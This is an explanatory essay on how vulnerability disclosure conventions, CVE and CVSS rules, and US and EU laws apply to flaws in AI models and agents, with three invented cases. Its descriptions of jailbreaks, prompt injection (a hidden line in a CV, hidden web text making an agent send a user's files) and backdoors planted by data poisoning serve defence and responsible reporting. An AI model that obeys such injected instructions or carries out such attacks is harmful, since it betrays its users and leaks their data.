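# Vulnerability disclosure law and the reporting of flaws in AI models and agents

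## How software flaws are reported and how AI flaws differ

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security weakness in a product to the company that makes it and, later, to the public. The person reporting is often an outsider, such as an academic, a hobbyist or a professional security researcher. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the software industry's disclosure conventions back about 30 years and proposes extending them to flaws in machine-learning models. Companies and governments now apply those conventions, and laws that developed around them, to AI models and to agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as a web browser or an email account.

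Much of how software flaws are reported carries over to AI, because a chatbot or an agent is a model wrapped in ordinary software. The model itself fits less easily, because engineers write software as explicit instructions, whereas a model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in its training data. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, treat it as an open question whether flaws in that behaviour need their own disclosure policies.

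### The life of a software flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that a home router sometimes accepts a blank password. If the researcher posted this online immediately, every owner of that router would be exposed until the maker fixed the flaw. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the researcher tells the maker first and publishes only after the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

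*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes how software flaws are reported and fixed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guide with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. The researcher goes no further into the system than needed to confirm the flaw, then privately sends the software's maker a report with a summary or a minimal demonstration. The maker acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days, then verifies the flaw, judges its severity and writes a fix. It should show the fix to the researcher to check that it works.

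Next, the flaw receives a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the international system for identifying publicly known vulnerabilities. With this number, a hospital and its equipment supplier can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Many makers can issue CVE numbers for their own products. Last, the maker publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, the cause and the remedy, and credits the researcher. The agencies advise against "silent fixes", which repair a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are then much less likely to install the new version.

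The parties seldom want the same publication date. Researchers generally want an early one, because publication warns users, earns the researchers credit and puts pressure on slow companies. Companies want time to build and test a fix, and some would prefer that nothing were published. Governments want to know early enough to protect their own networks, and a government that also runs hacking operations may find an unfixed flaw useful.

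Researchers and makers usually agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw from the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe coordinated disclosure as a hard-won compromise between the two groups, with embargoes that traditionally ran for a few months. CISA and its partners set no standard length. They warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Independent discovery is also getting easier. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* describes organisations preparing for attackers whose AI tools find flaws at "machine speed".

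If a flaw is in a component that many companies use, or if the maker does not answer, the researcher can report it to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes the report to all affected makers and manages the timing. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this work since 1988. Some companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. The payment may come with a confidentiality agreement, but CISA and its partners advise makers against blanket restrictions of this kind.

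Testing someone else's system can legally resemble breaking into it. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that good-faith researchers will not face lawsuits, prosecution or bans. In the agencies' sample clause, the company treats research that follows its policy as authorised and promises not to take legal action. Because a company can waive only its own claims, it promises only to make the authorisation known if a third party sues.

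### What counts as a flaw in an AI system

"Flaw" is the broadest term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a common reporting form for AI, uses it for any conditions or behaviour that allow someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker. For example, a shop's chatbot that invents a generous refund rule has a flaw even if every customer is honest. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, like the router's blank password. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred, so the refund flaw leads to an incident when a customer relies on the invented rule and loses money. Laws and registries define these terms more narrowly, each for its own purpose, and people still disagree about which AI flaws should receive CVE numbers.

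A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a pupil whose homework chatbot refuses to write whole essays might get one by asking for a play in which a character reads an essay aloud. That does little harm, but similar methods can extract help with weapons or cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, and a transferable one works on several developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although its experts now need more time to find one for certain models and categories of request.

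In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate for interview. Unlike the user in a jailbreak, who works against the developer's rules, the recruiter is a victim who has done nothing wrong and may never notice the attack.

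A model weakness is a flaw in the trained model itself, not in the software around it. Examples include leakage of training data and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A harmless backdoor might make a translation model answer in rhyme whenever it meets a certain rare word. Ordinary testing would probably miss it, because testers have no reason to try that word. Attackers can plant backdoors by poisoning a model's training data, and the UK AI Security Institute, summarising work from October 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, says this may be easier than researchers had believed. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the number of malicious documents needed at a few hundred.

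### Why the old procedure strains

Verification is the first stage to suffer, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. The same input can produce a refusal on Monday and a forbidden answer on Tuesday. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success. Then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, and *p* is about 7 per cent. An engineer who tried such an attack three times would see nothing wrong about four times in five, and might close a perfectly good report as invalid. (Real attackers learn from each failure, so the true pattern will be messier.)

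Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask reporters to measure how often a bad output appears for relevant prompts. That helps, but it does not establish what rate is unacceptable. Longpre and colleagues add that people who use a model over the internet often cannot see which version is running, and may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the developer has changed something.

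Many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities also have no known fix, while a small code change often fixes a software flaw, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Their example is the adversarial image, a picture altered to make an image-recognition model misread it. Researchers have studied these images for over a decade with little progress on defences. David C explains why prompt injection may have no fix either. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, the attacker slips a command into a field meant for data, and programmers can stop this by making the database treat the field strictly as data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both instructions and CVs. Developers can make the attack harder and limit what the system is able to do, but some risk remains.

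Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about jailbreaks. They say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They dispute Google's position that such fixes need long-term effort, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A case involving an AI agent offers some support for their view. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The test attack exploited conventional software flaws and hijacked the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

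These positions differ less than they seem to. A developer can often block a particular attack without stopping the general type of attack, so Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the two separately. A few flaws in conventional computing, such as the processor weakness Spectre, pose the same problem. This makes it hard to decide when an embargo on disclosure should end, because one that lasts "until the fix" could last forever if the flaw is general. Sinha and colleagues think longer timelines may be necessary, which is in some tension with the advice from CISA and its partners about long embargoes. In most cases, it seems more workable to end the embargo on a fixed date, with whatever partial defences exist by then.

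One flaw may also affect several developers. Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar systems. Software products can also share a flawed component, but a maker can check whether its product contains it. Two chatbots may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak even if they share no code, and the only way to find out is to try it on both. The finder may hesitate to do that, because probing for harmful outputs can breach each company's terms of use. If the finder tells only one developer, the others remain exposed. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Telling every developer means filling in more forms, and a leak becomes more likely because more people know about the flaw. Publication also has to wait for the slowest company.

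Developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Users can also switch off any filters that come with such a model.

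Old copies of ordinary software also persist, but most of their owners want security updates, whereas someone who keeps an open-weight model to misuse it does not want a fix. Publishing a jailbreak for that model could therefore help attackers for as long as copies survive. A backdoor is a stronger reason to go public because it endangers the people who downloaded the model. The developer has no complete list of them, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them.

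### Three invented cases

Case 1 is a shared jailbreak. A researcher finds a way of phrasing requests that gets chatbots from three competing developers to answer questions all three are set to refuse. It works in about four in ten attempts on one chatbot and less often on the other two. Each developer runs its model on its own servers, so it can change its safeguards without users having to do anything. The researcher has an ordinary account with each company and no research contract with any.

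In Case 2, an agent can read web pages and open its user's files. Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send those files to a stranger. The finder has confirmed this using dummy files, a test page and their own second account. The company that sells the agent built it on another company's model, and it is not obvious which company should fix the flaw. At first, nobody knows whether a criminal has already used the same trick on real users.

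In Case 3, a small company discovers a backdoor in an open-weight model it downloaded. The model writes sound code unless the request contains a rare phrase, which makes it write code with a security hole. Thousands of people have copies, and some have published modified versions. The company cannot tell whether the original developer planted the backdoor, someone poisoned the training data, or a third party altered the copy before the company downloaded it.

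### What the law asks of the maker

These cases don't specify a country because the same facts produce different duties in different places. Practice in the United States is mostly voluntary. Federal civilian agencies must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, but the July 2026 guide only makes recommendations for private companies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software products to notify the authorities when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. China's 2021 Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities require a maker to report any vulnerability it learns of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has used it.

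In Case 2, there is no sign of a real attack on the morning the finder's email arrives. Assuming that each law covers the agent at all, an American maker has no general duty to tell its government and the European duty to report exploitation has not yet begun, but in China the time limit for reporting has already started.

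## Deciding whether an AI flaw counts as a vulnerability

A finder first has to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability, because companies sort reports by type. OpenAI (2025), for example, gives CVE numbers to some security vulnerabilities in its products, but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" and asks people to report those through separate safety channels. The label can also affect whether the flaw gets a public record, whether the finder can claim a bounty and whether a legal deadline applies. The EU and China define "vulnerability" in their own laws, so a decision by the CVE programme does not settle whether a flaw meets the legal definition.

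### The CVE programme's test

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone can read, alter or block something they shouldn't. The definition also covers conditions or behaviour that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Much of the disagreement about AI is about whether a rule on what a model may say is a security policy.

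Numbering authorities, the organisations that the CVE programme authorises to assign CVE numbers, decide whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. If the product's maker is one, it usually decides first. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide instead. If the flaw is still private and the maker finds no vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute procedure. An authority may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules list AI as an example. An authority that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number.

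Case 1, the shared jailbreak, probably fails this test. Nobody has read another user's data, changed the system or taken it offline, so the researcher would have to argue that the developers' content rules are a security policy. That argument is plausible, since those rules exist partly to deny help to attackers. Even so, under a rule the programme clarified in August 2026, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rule does not mention AI, but it seems to fit trained refusals and content filters well, because they stop many forbidden requests and miss others. A jailbreak that works in four attempts out of ten does not obviously make a safeguard fundamentally ineffective, though a universal one that nearly always works might. If an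 authority did accept Case 1, each chatbot should get its own number unless the chatbots share the vulnerable code.

Case 2 passes easily, because the agent sends private files to a stranger. It is harder to decide which product to name, since the seller built the agent on another company's model. When one product is vulnerable because it uses another's functionality, the rules depend on whether that functionality can be used securely. If a careful company could build a safe agent on the same model, perhaps by asking the user before any file leaves the computer, each agent known to lack such protection would get its own number. If there is no secure way to use the model, one number covers them all. An authority that isn't sure should assign separate numbers. The dispute over whether prompt injection can be fixed therefore also affects how many records there are and whose product they name.

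In case 3, an authority "may" treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, but doesn't have to. Backdoors are among the examples. The record has to name at least one affected product, so the small company should compare its copy with the file the developer published. If they match, the developer's own release contains the backdoor, and the modified versions made from it may too. If they differ, someone may have altered the copy later, and the developer may have nothing to fix. If the developer planted the backdoor from the start, the wording about modification fits less well, because nobody modified the product. Authorities should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, and should publish a vulnerability if people other than the maker need to act on it.

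### Whether a model can have a vulnerability

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should almost never go to models, because a model is a file of parameters and the vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and runs it. NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through crafted queries. The flaw in that case is in the application that let the attacker's text through, since the database works as designed.

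NVIDIA asks of any proposed CVE for a model whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. When an attacker copies a model by querying it, NVIDIA blames the service for giving out too much detail or failing to control access. It regards revealing training data as normal model behaviour that the surrounding system should limit, and a jailbreak as the application's failure to detect or contain hostile input. When opening a model file runs malicious code, it blames an unsafe file format or the software that loads the file. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning that puts a reproducible backdoor into a particular set of weights, though it thinks checking where models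 and data come from is often a better remedy.

The strongest part of this argument is practical. A hospital can act on a notice to upgrade an agent to a specific version, but a notice that its chatbot's model "can be jailbroken" is less useful because the same is true of every chatbot it could buy.

The opposing view, which *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* calls outcome-oriented, is that the mechanism matters less than whether a security property has been broken. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, even if the model was working as designed. A router that accepts a blank password is also running its code as written. The comparison with SQL databases is imperfect, given David C's point that a language model does not separate commands from data.

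NVIDIA can reply that the application still controls what the agent is allowed to do. That seems right for Case 2, where the seller could block file transfers even if the model can still be easily tricked. The reply is less convincing for open-weight models. If such a model leaks personal data from its training set, an attacker can download the model and run it without any application that limits queries. A CVE number would warn companies choosing between models, provided the leak was worse in that model than in others, but it would not stop the leak.

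Others want a catalogue designed for AI. The security company Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that existing systems assume a patch or a change of settings will solve the problem, whereas poisoning corrupts what a model has learned and may stay hidden for a long time. It also says that the CVE programme's traditional scope excludes backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It wants new identifiers for AI risks, built into established systems such as CVE. Zafran's *No CVE no problem the dangerous blind spot in AI security* adds that the fault may be in the weights, the dataset, the software that fetches documents or the hosting configuration, which makes it hard to assign a single identifier.

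Palo Alto Networks overstates the gap a little, because the current rules do let an authority assign a CVE number to a backdoored product. A completely separate list would also have drawbacks, since Case 2 could belong on both lists and a company would have to search both. In December 2024, a CVE Board member raised a related worry that, without clear guidelines, outside organisations might shape the scope of CVEs in AI and produce inconsistencies (CVE Program, 2024). The case for a new catalogue looks strongest for jailbreaks, which can do real harm and mostly fall outside CVE.

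### What the registries do

Registries already record many prompt injections as ordinary software vulnerabilities. CVE records normally carry a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness. The code for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from developers' instructions.

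One example is a record from GitLab, a platform where teams store and edit code. The Common Weakness Enumeration lists it as CVE-2026-96893, published on 13 October 2026. Under certain conditions, the flaw let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make the agent run commands that appeared to come from other users. GitLab is a numbering authority, so it assigned the number itself. The record includes the affected versions (19.1 up to the fixes in 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2), a severity rating of 7.3 out of 10, an instruction to upgrade and a credit to the GitLab employee who found the flaw. NVIDIA wants records like this one, which names no model as the affected product.

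The number of records under CWE-1427 rose from 19 in mid-October to 32 in early December 2026. At least one looks like a mistake, because it describes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that has no apparent connection with language models. The total also understates how many AI products have CVEs, because ordinary bugs in AI software go under other codes. Under the guidance for CWE-1427, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in third-party material may need a different code. Authorities have used CWE-1427 for hidden instructions anyway, including in records for the agents Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha.

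An Amazon record from November complicates NVIDIA's position. A flaw in Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding service, could let an attacker run commands in a customer's development environment when the service was used with particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon listed Kiro Web as the affected product and fixed the problem there. The number therefore went to the application, as NVIDIA recommends, even though the choice of model helped determine who was at risk.

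Amazon published that record although customers did not need to take any action. OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. But the CVE programme has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so such flaws are eligible. Whether Case 2 gets a CVE number may therefore depend partly on which company sells the agent.

The CVE programme has been trying to write guidance on AI for more than two years. Its AI working group was already defining the guidance's scope in August 2024. The group then surveyed its members about which cases should get CVE numbers, and the CVE Board (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results". In October 2025 the Board discussed the group's draft playbook, which covered prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group thought that most problems arise in applications rather than models, a view close to NVIDIA's.

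The August 2026 rules contain no separate test for AI. The CVE Program's main AI-specific measure of 2026 covers AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. The programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for a six-month trial, including human validation and reproducible evidence, and leaves the ordinary rules in force. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the programme has made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary numbering authorities.

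### Scoring an attack that works some of the time

Most of these records carry a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score for an ordinary flaw adds a term for impact to a term for ease of exploitation. The ease-of-exploitation term is calculated from how remotely the attack works, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a victim has to do anything, but not from how often the attack succeeds.

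In Vibe-Trading, instructions on a web page could make the agent run commands with full control of the machine. The impact term is 5.87, the exploitation term is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84, and the total rounds up to 8.8. If the attack often failed because the model did not follow the hidden text, the scorer could change complexity from low to high, on the grounds that success depends on something outside the attacker's control. The factor of 0.77 would become 0.44, and the score would fall to 7.5. Complexity has no setting between low and high, so an attack that works 7 per cent of the time gets the same score as one that works half the time.

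A low success rate may not give much protection if attackers can easily repeat the attack. If 1,000 agents read a poisoned web page and the injection works 7 per cent of the time, about 70 of them will follow its instructions. A low success rate gives more protection if each attempt is expensive or likely to alert someone.

Scores for prompt injection vary widely, as these records show.

| Product | What a successful attack could do | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
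|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe-Trading | Run commands with full control of the machine | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Kiro Web | Run commands in a customer's hosted environment, with certain models | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run Python code without the required human consent | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Vikunja veans | Change a developer's code or run commands | 3.7 | 2.1 |

Some of the variation is reasonable. An attacker needs permission to edit a project to exploit the Vikunja flaw, whereas anyone with a web page could try the attack on Vibe-Trading. But Amazon rated the same flaw in Strands "high" under CVSS version 3.1 and "critical" under version 4.0. It scored the attack's complexity as high under 3.1 and low under 4.0, which has a separate field for conditions that must already exist.

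CVSS works less well for jailbreaks. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions but its own data and operation are unaffected, a scorer using version 3.1 would enter "none" for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the score would be zero. CVSS doesn't measure how dangerous the instructions are, so a finder does better to describe the possible harm in words.

### Fewer checks at the National Vulnerability Database

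Many security teams have relied on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a second assessment of these records. Its National Vulnerability Database copies every CVE record, and NIST aimed to add its own analysis to each, including a severity score and a list of affected products. It ended that policy on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but still had a backlog. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

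According to AlgeriaTech, NIST now gives priority to flaws that CISA knows attackers have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", such as products with elevated privileges or access to sensitive data. NIST still lists all other new records but labels them "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. It moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis of a particular record, which it will do as resources allow.

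The change applies to all software, but it probably affects small AI tools more than most. An open-source agent with a few thousand users may have no federal customers and no known attacks. It might count as critical software if it runs with high privileges, but its users can't assume that. For such a tool, the numbering authority's description and score may be the only ones available, and some records may have no score because the CVE rules don't require one. Losing a second opinion matters more for prompt injection because scorers have so little agreed practice for rating it. A company that uses agents should read the description of the attack and check it against what its own agents are allowed to do.

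### Four questions for the finder

1. What did the flaw violate? If someone can read, change or block something without permission, report it to the security team as a vulnerability. If the model only broke a content rule, use the company's safety channel. A coordinator may also be interested, and CERT/CC has published a note on jailbreaks.

2. Who suffers the harm? If it is the user or the company running the system, as in most prompt injection, explain what they stand to lose. If the user is the attacker and the harm falls on outsiders, a CVE number is unlikely and the report should describe the harm directly.

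3. Which component has to change? Send the report to whoever can change it. If that could be either the agent's seller or the model's developer, tell both, and tell each that the other knows.

4. Can someone else reproduce it? Record the version, date, settings and exact input, then repeat the test and count the successes. "It worked in 8 of 20 attempts" is much more useful than "it works". If the finder cannot reproduce the result, the report should state that too.

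## Checking whether the testing is lawful

A finder who repeats an attack 20 times to measure its success rate may breach the company's terms of use 20 times. Depending on the target, the finder may also commit a crime, and reporting the flaw afterwards does not necessarily excuse it. The legal risk depends mostly on whose computer the test reaches and whose data it returns. The harmfulness of the model's answer usually matters much less, with the grave exception of child abuse imagery.

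### The American hacking statute

The main US federal law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation, and people who have some access but use it to reach information that is off limits to them. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and companies can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was allowed to use that database and his reason for using it did not matter.

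In May 2022 the Justice Department narrowed the cases it would bring. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, rules out charges for exceeding authorised access unless code or configuration blocks access to part of the computer and the defendant knowingly accessed that part. Breaching the terms of a public website is not enough, but entering another user's account can be. Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows "good-faith security research", which means testing for or fixing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. When announcing the policy, the department warned that looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

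This policy gives researchers only limited protection. It is internal guidance, so a defendant cannot enforce it in court and the department can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing. Its definition also covers only security flaws. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty company HackerOne, says that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a study of whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men is hard to describe as a search for a security flaw, though such a study seldom involves access that anyone has forbidden.

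A federal prosecution also looks unlikely in Case 1, the shared jailbreak, because the researcher sends text to three services from ordinary accounts and reads the replies. The risk rises if a company tells the researcher in writing to stop. Prosecutors treat a clear cease-and-desist letter as ending authorisation once the recipient has read and understood it. Opening a new account under another name after such a letter could carry more legal risk than the original jailbreak.

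Civil claims are harder to predict. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers could sue researchers under the Act for using a model in unintended ways, though they call the legal analysis complex. They note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

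In Case 2, where the agent leaks files, the finder's use of dummy files and their own accounts matters legally as well as ethically. If the finder had put the hidden text on a busy public page, other people's agents would have sent real files, and the finder would have obtained private data without permission. It would be hard to argue that such a test was designed to avoid harm. The Act also makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer, which could apply if the finder made someone's agent delete files.

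The small company's testing in Case 3 carries the least legal risk. It is examining a backdoored model on its own computers, so it isn't accessing anyone else's. That would change if the company found a password for the developer's server in the download and tried it.

### Digital locks and terms of use

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It was written with works like encrypted films in mind, but software is also copyrighted, and researchers worried that a developer might argue that its safety filter is such a measure. Violators can be sued. A violation is also a crime if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private gain, which could include seeking a bounty.

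Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner. Supporters of AI research asked for another to cover tests for bias and other untrustworthy behaviour, but the Librarian refused in October 2024. The Register agreed that the research was important, but concluded that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201.

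The refusal was less of a defeat than it appears, because if a ban on a researcher's account isn't a section 1201 problem, a clever prompt sent from a valid account probably isn't one either. But a court could disagree. Breaking the encryption on a model stored in a phone app more clearly raises a section 1201 problem, and the researcher would need to show that the work fits the existing exemption for security research.

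Terms of use are the rules that an AI researcher is most likely to break. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of popular AI systems prohibited many of the tests behind published research on jailbreaks. A company can sue for breach of contract, but closing the account is cheaper and quicker. The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its system reproduced copyrighted images. The suspensions cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscription fees, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

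An account ban can end a research project without any legal action. This helps explain why so much early research used Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without an account that Meta could close. Downloaded models still come with licences, and Llama 2's ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

| Test | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | DMCA section 1201 | Terms or licence |
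|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model from one's own account | Low risk unless the company has withdrawn permission | Probably does not apply | Often a breach, and the company may close the account |
| Attacking an agent | Low risk with one's own accounts and dummy data, high if the attack reaches other people's | Probably does not apply to text alone, but may apply if the tester breaks a software lock | Often a breach |
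| Examining downloaded weights | Does not apply if all the work stays on one's own computer | Does not apply to openly published files, but may apply to encrypted ones | Depends on the licence |

### Intrusion law in the European Union

The EU has no single rule for security researchers. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires each member state to criminalise accessing a system without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Each state writes its own offences and defences, which differ a good deal.

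Belgium has protected researchers by statute since February 2023. They must act without intent to harm, do no more than is necessary to prove the flaw, and get consent from the national cybersecurity centre before publishing. Since 2024 they have also had to send the affected organisation and the centre a short notice within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full one within 72 hours. Portugal added an exception for researchers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It does not cover methods such as phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and the researcher may not seek financial benefit beyond normal professional pay.

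The Netherlands relies on prosecutors' discretion, as the US Justice Department does. Dutch prosecutors ask whether the researcher acted in the public interest, went no further than necessary, and could have used a less intrusive method. This approach is less certain than the Belgian rule but more flexible, since a researcher who misses a deadline does not automatically lose protection.

German law had no comparable exception as of 2025. In one German case, a programmer investigating a fault in a retailer's software found a password stored in it as plain text. He used it to connect to the database of the software's maker, Modern Solution, found that it exposed the data of about 700,000 shoppers, and reported the problem. A court fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and a higher court upheld the conviction that November. He had found the password in software on a customer's own computer, but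 used it to enter a database held elsewhere. Anyone who finds a working key inside a downloaded agent runs the same risk by using it. The German justice ministry drafted an exception for researchers in 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

The researcher, the server and the company may each be in a different country, and a Belgian defence does not bind a German prosecutor. The cautious approach is to follow the strictest law that might apply, or to test only on one's own equipment. (China also limits what researchers may publish.)

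### What a company's safe harbor can promise

A safe harbor usually combines permission to test with a promise not to sue. The permission matters because access with the owner's consent is generally not hacking. GitHub, for example, treats research that follows its bounty rules as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the DMCA. It also promises not to notify the police about accidental or good-faith violations.

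A company can waive only its own claims, so it cannot stop prosecutors from bringing a case. In Case 2, permission from the agent's seller does not cover attacks on the model developer's servers.

A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, so the 2024 proposal from Longpre and colleagues had two parts. The legal part was a promise not to sue over good-faith research into any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy forbids. The technical part was a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts, or at least to restore them after a fair appeal. At the time, existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

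Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain legal protection. Under the paper's proposal, that protection depends on what people did, judged afterwards, so anyone who misused the results would lose it. This works for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because an automated system has to decide at once whether to block a suspicious series of prompts. The paper therefore also suggests that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. It acknowledges that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

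OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic safety research, although the paper found the new scope somewhat unclear. A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and 32 colleagues, 2025) called more broadly for disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, with legal safe harbors, standard report forms and shared rules of conduct for researchers. It also urged governments to favour externally tested systems when buying AI. Nadine Johnson, a co-author and policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection.

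In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced standard safe harbor terms for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts them authorises good-faith AI research and promises not to sue over it, as safe harbors usually do. It also grants researchers a limited exemption from its terms of service and supports them if a third party makes a claim. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. According to HackerOne, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively.

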